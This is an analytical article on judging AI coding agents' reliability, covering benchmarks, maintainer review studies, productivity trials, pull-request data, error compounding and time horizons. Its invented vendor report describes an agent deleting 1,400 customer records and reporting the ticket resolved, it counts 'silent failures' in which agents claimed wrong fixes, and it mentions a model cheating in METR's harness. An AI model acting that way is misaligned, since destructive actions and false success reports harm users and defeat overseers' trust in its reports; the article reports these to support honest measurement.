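Companies that build agents for sale seem to publish much less than this, at least about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition, covers 30 prominent agents. According to the summary in *AI Agent Safety Transparency Gap* (Liarokapis, 2026), four agents had their own system cards, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no published evidence of testing by outsiders. The index relies on public information and correspondence, so some companies may have run tests they kept private. According to the AI Agent Index website, its team gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and 23% responded. The index covers safety rather than success rates,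 but a buyer will probably have to ask for both.

### What advertising law requires

In the United States, an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it, so a test run after a complaint comes too late. The FTC set out this rule in a policy statement in the 1980s, and it applies to AI products as it does to any others. If an advertisement mentions a level of support, such as "tests show 95%", the advertiser must have at least that support. Otherwise, the evidence required depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of getting the evidence and what experts would consider reasonable.

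The rule sets no sample size or confidence level, but it does require the evidence to fit the claim. Workado's evidence did not fit what it advertised about its detector of AI-written text. A literally true figure can also deceive if the advertisement leaves out something customers need to understand it. For example, "Resolves 95% of tickets" might mislead customers if the agent hands back 40% of tickets and the figure counts only the rest.

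In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Pieces denied wrongdoing, but agreed that if it advertises such figures, it will explain what they mean and how it calculated them. To support that rate by direct testing at 95% confidence, the company would have needed about 300,000 independent summaries with no severe errors, and a reliable way to recognise severe errors.

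### A filled-in report

A vendor that followed all of this might publish something like the following, with invented numbers:

> We tested version 4.1 of our agent, with the model, prompts and settings listed in the appendix. An outside tester drew 306 tickets at random, about ten from each of 30 Python repositories we had never worked on. All the tickets arrived after we finished the agent. Before any run, the tester excluded six tickets whose code no longer built. The agent had one run per ticket, limited to one hour and $5, and could retry within those limits. Two engineers from outside our company checked every repair the agent reported as finished.

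| | Bugs with steps to reproduce | Other bugs | Feature requests | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible tickets | 180 | 75 | 45 | 300 |
| Handed back without an attempt | 9 | 25 | 27 | 61 |
| Resolved without help | 150 | 36 | 9 | 195 |
| Resolved with human help | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Timed out or crashed | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Failed, and the agent reported it | 7 | 4 | 2 | 13 |
| Silent failures | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 |
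| Coverage | 95% | 67% | 40% | 80% |
| Success on attempts | 88% | 72% | 50% | 82% |
| Success on all tickets | 83% | 48% | 20% | 65% |
| 95% interval for success on all tickets | 76% to 89% | 36% to 60% | 11% to 34% | 57% to 72% |
| Finished repairs that were wrong | 4% | 12% | 31% | 7% |
| Severe failures | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

> The severe failure was also silent. While fixing an invoicing bug, the agent deleted 1,400 customer records from a test copy of the database and reported the ticket as resolved. People spent 95 minutes on the six rescued tickets. The intervals assume a correlation of 0.1 between tickets from the same repository. If the six excluded tickets counted as failures, overall success would be 64%.

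A buyer could reasonably give this agent reproducible bugs to fix and check a sample of the repairs. For feature requests, the buyer would do better to use people or review everything the agent produces, because four of the 13 features it reported as finished were wrong. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from 13% to 58%. The agent had one severe failure in 239 attempts, which is compatible with a rate of about one to 23 per thousand, so the buyer should keep it away from live customer data until somebody has run a larger test.

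The vendor could still advertise a flattering number from the table. The agent reported fixing 156 reproducible bugs and actually fixed 150 of them, so "96% accurate" would be true of the fixes it reported. But a customer who sends the agent every ticket should expect it to resolve about 65%.

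## From test sets to real software work

A vendor can count every failure honestly and still mislead customers if the test tasks differ from the customers' work. External validity is the extent to which test results hold for the work people need done. SWE-bench Verified does fairly well in one respect, because the model starts with what a maintainer would see. Epoch AI, a research group, calls the setup realistic. But a maintainer also has to work out what a vague request means, get colleagues to accept the change and deal with its consequences later.

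### How benchmark tasks differ from real work

| | Typical benchmark task | Real software work | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | A written issue describes the problem | Requests are often vague or change halfway | Too high |
| Duration | Minutes to a few hours | Often days or weeks | Too high |
| Checks | Automatic tests decide | A reviewer also judges design and style | Usually too high |
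| Code | Public and often famous | Mostly private | Too high |
| Colleagues | Nobody answers questions or comments on a draft | Colleagues do both | Usually too low |
| Maintenance | The task ends with the grade | Other people may have to change the code for years | Too high |

Some of these differences can also make a benchmark task harder than the original job. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that people wrote issues for each other and often settled the details in long discussions. The issue alone may therefore leave out something that the tests check. On a real project, though, colleagues can interfere with the agent's work by fixing the same bug first or rewriting the file it is editing, which doesn't happen in a benchmark.

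The size of each effect will vary between firms, so nobody can calculate an agent's success rate at work by applying a fixed reduction to its benchmark score. Researchers have instead changed one condition at a time or observed agents on real jobs.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patch

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) isolates the effect of automatic grading. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

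The maintainers judged each patch as they would in their normal work, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. METR also gave them 47 of the original human repairs, which the projects had accepted years before, and they accepted only 68% of these. To allow for this strictness and disagreement, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

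After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the models' test scores on average, compared with 35 points without it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human repairs. The 95% interval for the maintainers' acceptance rate on human work runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Even if the true rate were 54%, the average gap would still be around 17 points.

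Many of the rejected patches fixed the bug in clumsy or non-standard code, while others failed to fix it or broke something else. The acceptance rate was hardly higher for Claude Opus 4 than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches that would once have failed the tests were now rejected only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. A buyer may not care about style in a script that runs once, so METR also tried a lower standard. It counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to an acceptable change. About 85% of the human repairs met this standard, but the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores.

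Some features of the study favoured the agents. For example, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask a contributor to add. But each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after criticism. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human repairs, which could have put the agents at a further disadvantage. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of passing review, and expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems.

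The newest model in the study dates from 2025. METR found some evidence that acceptance was improving about 10 points per year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was barely distinguishable from noise when the analysis included only models that had led the field at their release. The study therefore can't be used to predict the gap for current agents. It shows that the gap can be large, and a buyer can measure it for a new agent with a few days of reviewers' time.

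### Developers' time with and without AI

A patch that a reviewer rejects may still save time if it takes ten minutes to correct. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR that tested whether AI tools save time. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. When AI tools were allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro.

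In METR's study of developer productivity, tasks took 19% longer with AI. Domenic, a participant who worked on the browser library jsdom, gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 40% for the slowdown. Yet the developers believed AI had made them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). A vendor's survey of satisfied users is therefore weak evidence that an agent saves them time.

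If developers had chosen when to use AI, they might have used it for the easy tasks, and AI would have looked faster than it was. Random assignment avoids this problem, which affects most evidence from real work. But the trial measured people working with tools from early 2025, not agents working alone. The developers also worked on code they knew very well, where they needed the least help. Somebody new to a project could benefit more.

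METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In February 2026, METR reported that the results were unreliable, mainly because many more developers declined to take part, as they didn't want to work without AI even on a random share of their tasks. If the people who benefit most from AI stay out of a trial, its estimate of the benefit will probably be too low. Bowley warns against posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost, since METR had drawn no such conclusion.

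TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers made these predictions before each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so the assignment did not influence them. The reanalysis has the same recruitment problem as the trial, but it suggests that developers can partly tell which tasks suit AI. If they delegate those tasks and keep the others, the results on delegated work will look better than the results on all work.

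METR, as quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on longer jobs that people have paid for. It has 240 freelance projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects span 23 fields and took over 6,000 hours of human work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The average project therefore took a professional more than 25 hours, while an engineer could finish most tasks in SWE-bench Verified within an hour.

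For each project, three human evaluators compare the agent's work with the work a client paid a professional to produce, and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. Scale Labs, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

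Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best agent's automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, or from about 6 of 240 projects to about 39. The 95% interval for the newer figure is about 12% to 21%, so chance cannot explain the rise. Models released since July may well do better.

Few of these projects resemble a maintenance ticket. They include architecture, animation, audio and 3D design as well as data analysis and web apps, so the 16.1% is a poor estimate of how well agents fix Python bugs. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and relatively self-contained. Even a very high score would not show that an agent could take over a whole profession, because much professional work is finding out what to do and coordinating with others.

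A low overall rate does not show that agents are reliable only on narrow tasks, either. An agent could get the same rate by completing nearly every project in four fields and none in the rest, or by completing about one in six in every field. Results by field would distinguish these cases, but with 240 projects in 23 fields, there are only about ten per field. If an agent completed four out of ten, its true rate in that field could be anywhere from 17% to 69%.

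### Code changes inside Google

Some of the newest evidence from real software work comes from AI companies' own engineers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research and development as a whole. Agents had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that, according to Google's AI lab, DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

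The 88% figure counts changes in which an engineer steered the agent, so it is not a failure rate. Steering includes both rescuing a broken patch and choosing between two good designs at the start. Some engineers may also step in out of habit or because company rules require it. The figure does not separate bug fixes from new features, so readers can't tell from it whether the other 12% of changes were of one narrow kind. It is still useful to a buyer who expects to leave an agent unattended, because one of the world's leading AI developers rarely works that way.

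Companies publish how much code AI writes more often than they publish agents' success rates. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75% in 2026, with engineers reviewing the code. People may still steer most of the changes. If an agent writes 950 lines of a 1,000-line change after an engineer has corrected its plan in one sentence, AI wrote 95% of the code, but the agent did not do the job alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. This figure also measures the volume of code, not how often agents succeed.

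In late November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building new models a major factor in the lab's progress. This sounds more optimistic than the October report, but both could be right, since AI can contribute a great deal to work that people direct. Neither gives a success rate for unattended work.

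### Agents' pull requests in public projects

Public repositories hold far more examples of agents at work than any company has published. Many studies use AIDev, a collection of pull requests by Claude Code, Cursor, Devin, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex. The collection covers 24 December 2024 to 4 August 2025, according to *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), so its agents are much weaker than those on sale now. Maintainers had merged 19,881 (67%) of the 29,669 code-changing pull requests in that study.

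In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), maintainers accepted 83.8% of agent-assisted pull requests and 91.0% of human ones. The agent was Claude Code, and the human pull requests came from the same authors and projects, as *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) notes. This makes the comparison fairer than one between different projects, but authors may still give the agent different tasks from those they do themselves.

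*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reported much worse results for agents, with projects rejecting 46.4% of bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude. This study counted only bug fixes and covered more agents, so the two rates don't contradict each other.

A rejection doesn't always mean that the code was wrong. A closer look at 306 unmerged pull requests in the study of bug fixes found 14 reasons. Some fixes were incomplete, took the wrong approach or failed the project's tests. In some cases, the agent lost its session or produced no code. But other fixes just had low priority. In the Claude Code study, most rejections came from the project's circumstances, such as another developer having made the same change. Other pull requests were experiments that their developers never meant to merge.

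*Reviewing Beyond the Change* describes two further studies that found different main causes of rejection. When people classified the rejected pull requests by hand, the most common problems were reviewers who never finished, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. A language model that classified only those with review comments found mostly functional failures. The second method excludes pull requests that nobody reviewed, since they have no comments, so it misses much of the neglect that the first one found.

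An acceptance rate understates how much of an agent's work is correct when maintainers ignore good patches, and overstates it when they merge bad ones without looking closely.

### What happens after the merge

Accepted code can also fail later. If maintainers accept 80 of an agent's 100 patches and 12 of those need a correction within 90 days, only 68 were accepted and needed no correction in that time. Human patches need corrections too, so a fair study tracks both agent and human patches in the same repositories.

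*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) tracked lines of code in public repositories from May 2025 to May 2026 and sorted later changes by purpose. It identified agents' work from author names, email addresses and signatures in each project's history. This method is practical on a large scale, but it misses code that a developer copied from an agent and submitted without crediting it.

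*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that several studies of this type have reached different conclusions. Popescu and colleagues found that human commits (saved sets of changes) kept all their added lines slightly more often than commits by any agent. Another study found that agents' code disappeared at about the same rate as human code but was corrected about 1.5 times as often. Sawada and colleagues found that people most often changed AI-generated files to extend a feature and human-written files to fix a bug. They also found that human developers did about 83% of the maintenance on the AI-generated files.

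Kraishan counted follow-up changes to the most heavily edited file in each pull request over 90 days. No agent's work needed more changes than human work by this measure, but projects reverted Devin's pull requests more often, as *Will It Survive?* (2026) reports.

These results differ partly because each study measured something different. A line of code may be deleted because it was wrong or because the program no longer needed it, and it may survive because it is correct or because nobody uses the feature it belongs to. The length of the study also matters, since three weeks is enough to catch a crash but not a design that makes next year's feature harder to build. Corrections and reversals are better evidence about reliability than the survival of lines, because they more often mean that something was wrong.

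### Acceptance by type of task

If an agent is reliable only on narrow tasks, its acceptance rate should be high for some types of work and low for others. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found a pattern like this across several agents:

| Type of pull request | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Chores, such as routine upkeep | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
| New features | 66.1% |
| Performance improvements | 55.4% |

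*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) compared five agents. Codex had an average acceptance rate of 83% that changed little between task types, and it was the only agent above 80% for both features and bug fixes. Copilot averaged 45%. On bug fixes alone, the agents ranged from 42% to 82%. If these figures are taken at face value, the other agents were narrower than Codex, which counts against any claim that all agents of that period were reliable only on a few kinds of task.

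But reviewers could have produced the same pattern by missing more mistakes in documentation, where a mistake rarely crashes anything. Suppose 65% of an agent's changes are correct, for both documentation and features. Documentation reviewers accept 95% of the correct changes and 60% of the wrong ones, while feature reviewers accept 90% and 20%. Acceptance rates would be about 83% for documentation and 66% for features, almost exactly as in the table, even though the agent is equally good at both.

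Some evidence suggests that projects review agents' documentation lightly. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) examined 1,997 documentation pull requests, 1,478 of them written by agents. In 34.5% of the cases where projects had accepted an agent's edits, no person later deleted anything from the same files. This could mean that the edits were good or that nobody read them carefully. According to the study, existing review practices don't automatically catch unreliable documentation.

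Reviewers may also treat agents differently. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Copilot's pull requests received 4.94 reviews on average and Codex's 1.39, while projects accepted 68.0% of Copilot's and 77.9% of Codex's. Stricter review could explain Copilot's lower acceptance rate, but worse patches could explain both the lower rate and the extra reviews. Copilot's 68.0% is also far above its 45% in the other study, probably because the two studies selected or counted pull requests differently.

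### How users' choices can imitate a narrow agent

Users decide which tasks an agent gets, and this can make its success rate differ between task types even if every reviewer is perfect. Suppose an agent resolves 90% of easy tickets and 40% of hard ones, whatever their type, and that half of all documentation tickets and half of all feature requests are easy. The agent would resolve 65% of each type if it received them all.

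Developers can easily recognise a simple documentation ticket, so they give the agent 90 easy ones and 10 hard ones. They find the difficulty of feature tickets harder to judge, so they give it 50 easy ones and 50 hard ones.

| | Easy tickets delegated | Hard tickets delegated | Success on delegated tickets | Success if the agent received all tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 90 | 10 | 85% | 65% |
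| Features | 50 | 50 | 65% | 65% |

The agent's success depends on how hard the ticket is, and the developers are better at spotting easy documentation tickets than easy feature tickets. A vendor who saw only the delegated tickets might therefore wrongly conclude that the agent is reliable on documentation but not on features.

Selection can also hide an agent's narrowness. If developers learn that it fails at most features, they may delegate only tiny ones. Its success rate on features could then rise to 85% even though the agent hadn't improved, and the two types would look the same. Users may also discard bad patches before opening a pull request, which would keep those failures out of the public data.

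A buyer can measure the effect of selection at its own firm. For each new ticket, a developer first records whether they would give it to the agent. The buyer then draws a random sample of all the tickets and has the agent attempt them regardless of the developer's answer. Suppose the developers would have delegated 120 of 200 sampled tickets, and the agent resolves 102 of these (85%) but only 32 of the other 80 (40%). Its success rate would be 85% in everyday use, where developers choose its tickets, but 67% if the firm sent it everything.

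To tell whether the agent is narrow or the reviewers are stricter on some types of ticket, the buyer can do the same for each type and mix in human patches, as METR did. Suppose reviewers accept 82% of the agent's documentation changes and 66% of its features. If they accept 95% of human documentation changes and 75% of human features, the agent reaches 86% of the human rate on documentation and 88% on features, so there is no sign that it is narrower than the people it works with. If they instead accept 95% of human features, the agent reaches only 69% of the human rate there, and the difference between the types probably comes from the agent.

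## The argument that only narrow agents can be relied on

Many engineers and vendors believe that agents have to be narrow to be reliable. They usually argue from arithmetic rather than test results:

1. Errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time gets 50 steps in a row right only 60.5% of the time.
2. Narrow tasks take fewer steps and vary less, so they offer fewer chances to fail.
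3. A fixed workflow takes decisions away from the agent, which can't get a decision wrong if it never makes it.
4. Reliability therefore requires narrowness, and buyers should prefer specialised agents to general ones.

The systems engineer Utkarsh Kanwat, quoted in TechSpot's *Software engineer on the real state of AI agents*, assumes that an agent completes each step correctly 95% of the time, which he calls optimistic. At that rate, it would complete a five-step task 77% of the time and a 20-step task only 36% of the time. Even at 99% per step, it would complete the 20-step task about 82% of the time, but Kanwat thinks production systems need at least 99.9% reliability. The same figures appear in Serokell's company blog post *The Real Limits of AI Agents in 2025*. Serokell writes that its agent for server operations works "precisely because it's not truly autonomous". The agent carries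 out three to five well-defined operations, which staff can undo, and it sometimes asks a person to confirm.

Real requests also vary more than those in a demonstration. In an interview with the IEEE Computer Society, Debnath contrasts a demo user who wants a meeting at 3 p.m. with a real one who wants it "next week, but not on Tuesday". To handle the second request, the agent must compare several calendars and time zones. In *A Pragmatic View Of AI Agents In The Enterprise*, the consultancy Oliver Wyman concludes more generally that agents are reliable when "tasks have a narrow, well-defined scope and strong constraints".

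### Errors that the agent can repair

Multiplying per-step success rates is correct for an agent that never repairs a mistake, but the result depends on what counts as a step. A bug fix could be counted as five stages or 20 commands, and at 95% per step, the same fix would have a 77% or 36% chance of success. Measuring success on whole tickets and calculating the per-step rate from that is safer. An agent that resolves 80% of tickets and uses 50 commands on each has an effective success rate of about 99.6% per command, taking into account any mistakes it repairs.

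Suppose an agent makes an error on a fraction e of its steps, later catches and repairs a fraction d of those errors, and spoils a fraction f of its correct steps by "fixing" them. Its net failure rate per step is

e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f

If e is 1%, d is 80% and f is zero, the net rate is 0.2%, and the agent completes 50 steps 90% of the time instead of 60.5%.

This does not require a checker more reliable than the agent that made the error, contrary to Kowal's objection in *Compound failure*. A checker that catches only half the errors and spoils no correct steps raises success over 50 steps to 78%. But if it also spoils one correct step in 200, success falls back to about 61%, so a careless checker can be worthless.

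Software agents can often use tests as well as their own judgement. Results for GPT-5.4 from Wang and colleagues, who compared ways of spending five attempts on Terminal-Bench tasks, show how much this matters:

| | Five independent attempts | Five attempts, each revising the last |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never sees test results | 79.2% | 73.0% |
| Tests guide revisions and pick the final answer | 87.1% | 93.3% |

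Revising earlier work beat starting afresh by six points when the agent had test results, but lost by six points when it didn't, and then did slightly worse than a single attempt (75.3%). Six points is only five or six tasks, but the averages over three models show the same pattern. A customer's weaker tests would probably help less. Compounding is therefore a more serious problem for work that the agent has no good way to check.

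Prove AI's *The compound reliability problem* argues that an agent's errors are worse than independent errors, because later steps build on an earlier misunderstanding. This can make a mistake harder to find and more damaging. But multiplying the success rates of the steps already counts a run as failed after one unrepaired error, so later errors can't make it fail again. When errors cluster, multiplying the average success rate per step makes the agent look worse than it is. If an agent misunderstands one ticket in 100 and gets every step of it wrong, but handles the other 99 perfectly, it gets 99% of its steps right and resolves 99% of its tickets.

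### How success falls with length

Longer tasks are harder for agents. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time a task takes humans strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. METR concluded that agents often struggled more with long sequences of actions than with single steps.

METR expresses this as a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled professionals first attempt most of the tasks to establish how long each one takes a human. METR then fits a curve to the agent's success rate at different task lengths. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed 50% and 80% of the time. Both are measured in human working time, not in how long the agent runs.

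If errors came at a constant rate and the agent never repaired them, its success rate on a task of length t would be 0.5^(t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, which would imply an 80% horizon of nearly four hours. METR's 80% figure for the most advanced model at around that time was only about 1 hour 10 minutes. At that length, a constant error rate would have given about 93% success rather than 80%. The 12-hour estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but even a 5.3-hour horizon would imply 86%. Many failures on tasks of about an hour therefore had some cause other than accumulated small errors.

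METR's results for GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, suggest that its success rate varied between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so if GPT-5 had succeeded half the time on every task, it would have succeeded in all six runs on fewer than 2% of them.

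Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily above that range. Cutting a five-hour job into half-hour pieces could therefore help a lot, but cutting a half-hour job into three-minute pieces might not.

Another check uses OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports how often agents completed research tasks without human help. If tasks twice as long had twice as many steps, with the same error rate per step, their success rate would be the square of the rate on the shorter tasks.

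| | Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | Tasks of 4 to 8 hours | Prediction for 4 to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 5% |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 21% |

Agents did much better on the longer tasks than the calculation predicts. The lengths are estimates, and the researchers may have delegated only the more suitable long tasks. Errors could also compound within each task, but at rates that vary widely between tasks. In either case, one error rate for all work gives poor predictions.

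METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure presumably refers to a 50% success rate, METR's usual headline level. Human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

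The exact horizons depend heavily on how METR measures them. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons themselves would change by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people's speeds typically differ. METR (2026) also detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same harness, so Sol's horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those runs.

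Horizons at higher success rates are much shorter, especially for everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons for real research work. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave estimates 33 and 41 times as long for comparable models. Naam's comparison combines several estimates, and the companies' tasks may have failed because of unclear requests or missing access rather than length. Still, a buyer who needs 80% success shouldn't assume that jobs as long as a working week are safe to hand over.

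METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR's chart therefore doesn't show how long a task can be before an agent's success rate falls below the 99.9% that Kanwat wants.

### Long tasks and broad work

A narrow task can be long, and a broad range of work can consist of short tasks:

| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
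|---|---|---|
| One kind of work | Labelling incoming tickets | Moving 400 database queries to a new library |
| Many kinds of work | Small fixes in any language | Building and running a whole product |

Errors compound within a task but not from one independent task to the next. METR similarly says of its time horizons that a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. If an agent fixes a Python bug, updates a manual and answers a question about billing, a mistake in the manual doesn't make the billing answer wrong. A broad agent may still fail because it lacks a skill, but compounding errors are no reason to expect that.

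Narrowness does not guarantee success either. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for users. Both are specialised work. The second may involve longer tasks, but the 54-point gap is much larger than the 11-point gap between the two length bands in October.

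Some work is hard for agents because it requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff scored the results. None of the designs was good enough to use, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing evaluations is a narrow job, but no program can check the result.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This supports the claim that general agents aren't yet reliable across varied office work, but not the claim that a specialised agent would be.

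### When a fixed workflow helps

Making an agent follow steps in a fixed order can prevent mistakes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a healthcare team that uses an agent to prepare requests for insurance approval. The agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each step, but it can't skip the coverage check.

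The designer of a workflow has to foresee the cases that will arrive. Suppose a workflow succeeds on 97% of the tickets it was designed for and 10% of all others, while a flexible agent succeeds on 90% and 70%. The workflow does better only if at least about 90% of tickets are of the expected kind. When 95% are, the workflow resolves 93% of all tickets and the agent 89%, but when only 80% are, the workflow resolves 80% and the agent 86%. The workflow could avoid many wrong repairs by handing unexpected tickets back, but only if it can recognise them.

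Workflows can also break when the model changes. Pan and colleagues report that prompts, control logic and tests can become tied to one model's behavior. One team had to keep old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade would have broken its agent.

### How firms limit their agents

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or in pilot projects. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents and based their main results on the 86 whose systems were in use or on trial. Most of these firms kept their agents on a short lead:

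| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Agents that take at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% of surveyed systems |
| Agents that take fewer than 5 | 47% of surveyed systems |
| Agents that follow a structured workflow | 16 of 20 teams |
| People check the output | 74% of surveyed systems |
| Evaluation without a formal benchmark | 15 of 20 teams |

Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks. Other teams gave agents read-only access or required approval before important actions. Builders of research prototypes reported that their agents took many more steps.

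Agents' failures are part of the reason. Several teams said that correctness problems grew with the complexity of the task, and more respondents ranked technical performance, including reliability, as their top development challenge than ranked compliance or governance first. But teams also cited response times, the difficulty of connecting agents to old systems and the lack of good tests for their own work. A bank might require approval for an agent's payments no matter how good the agent was, as it often does for payments by its staff.

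The survey can't separate these causes. A firm that always stops its agent after ten steps doesn't find out how often the agent would have finished correctly if allowed to continue. Pan and colleagues also studied mostly systems that had reached users, and had no comparison group of freer agents that firms had tried and abandoned. Their results are good evidence that firms in 2025 got acceptable reliability by limiting their agents, but weak evidence that this was the only way to get it.

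A firm can test whether an agent needs to be limited to narrow tasks by letting it continue, on a copy of the firm's systems, past the point where a person normally steps in. If the agent's unaided result is as good as the supervised one on 290 of 300 tickets, the limit is mostly caution. If it is as good on only 180, the firm has good reason to keep the limit.

### Specialised products built on general models

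Specialised and general agents differ less than their names suggest. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and 14 used models without extra training. The teams specialised their agents mainly through prompts, tools and workflows, so the agents depended on the same general models as their competitors.

The Terminal-Bench experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison on the same software tasks. When the agents never saw test results, five independent attempts with the minimal harness nearly always beat automatic tailoring. Only Claude Opus 4.6 did better with a tailored harness, and only when it had a separate one for each task (76.0% against 74.7%). Opus 4.6 also scored slightly higher on SWE-bench Pro with the Center for AI Safety's simple common harness than Anthropic had reported.

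These results count against the assumption that a more elaborate or specialised harness is more reliable. They don't show that specialised products are useless, because Wang and colleagues studied automatic changes to a harness, and engineers who spend months on a customer's rules and tools might achieve much more.

Even if errors compound and workflows help, it doesn't follow that buyers should choose a specialised agent. A buyer could use a general coding agent narrowly by giving it only reproducible bugs, limiting its permissions and requiring it to run the tests. If the specialised product resolves 88% and the general one 87% of the same set of tickets, the buyer might prefer whichever costs less or is easier to replace.

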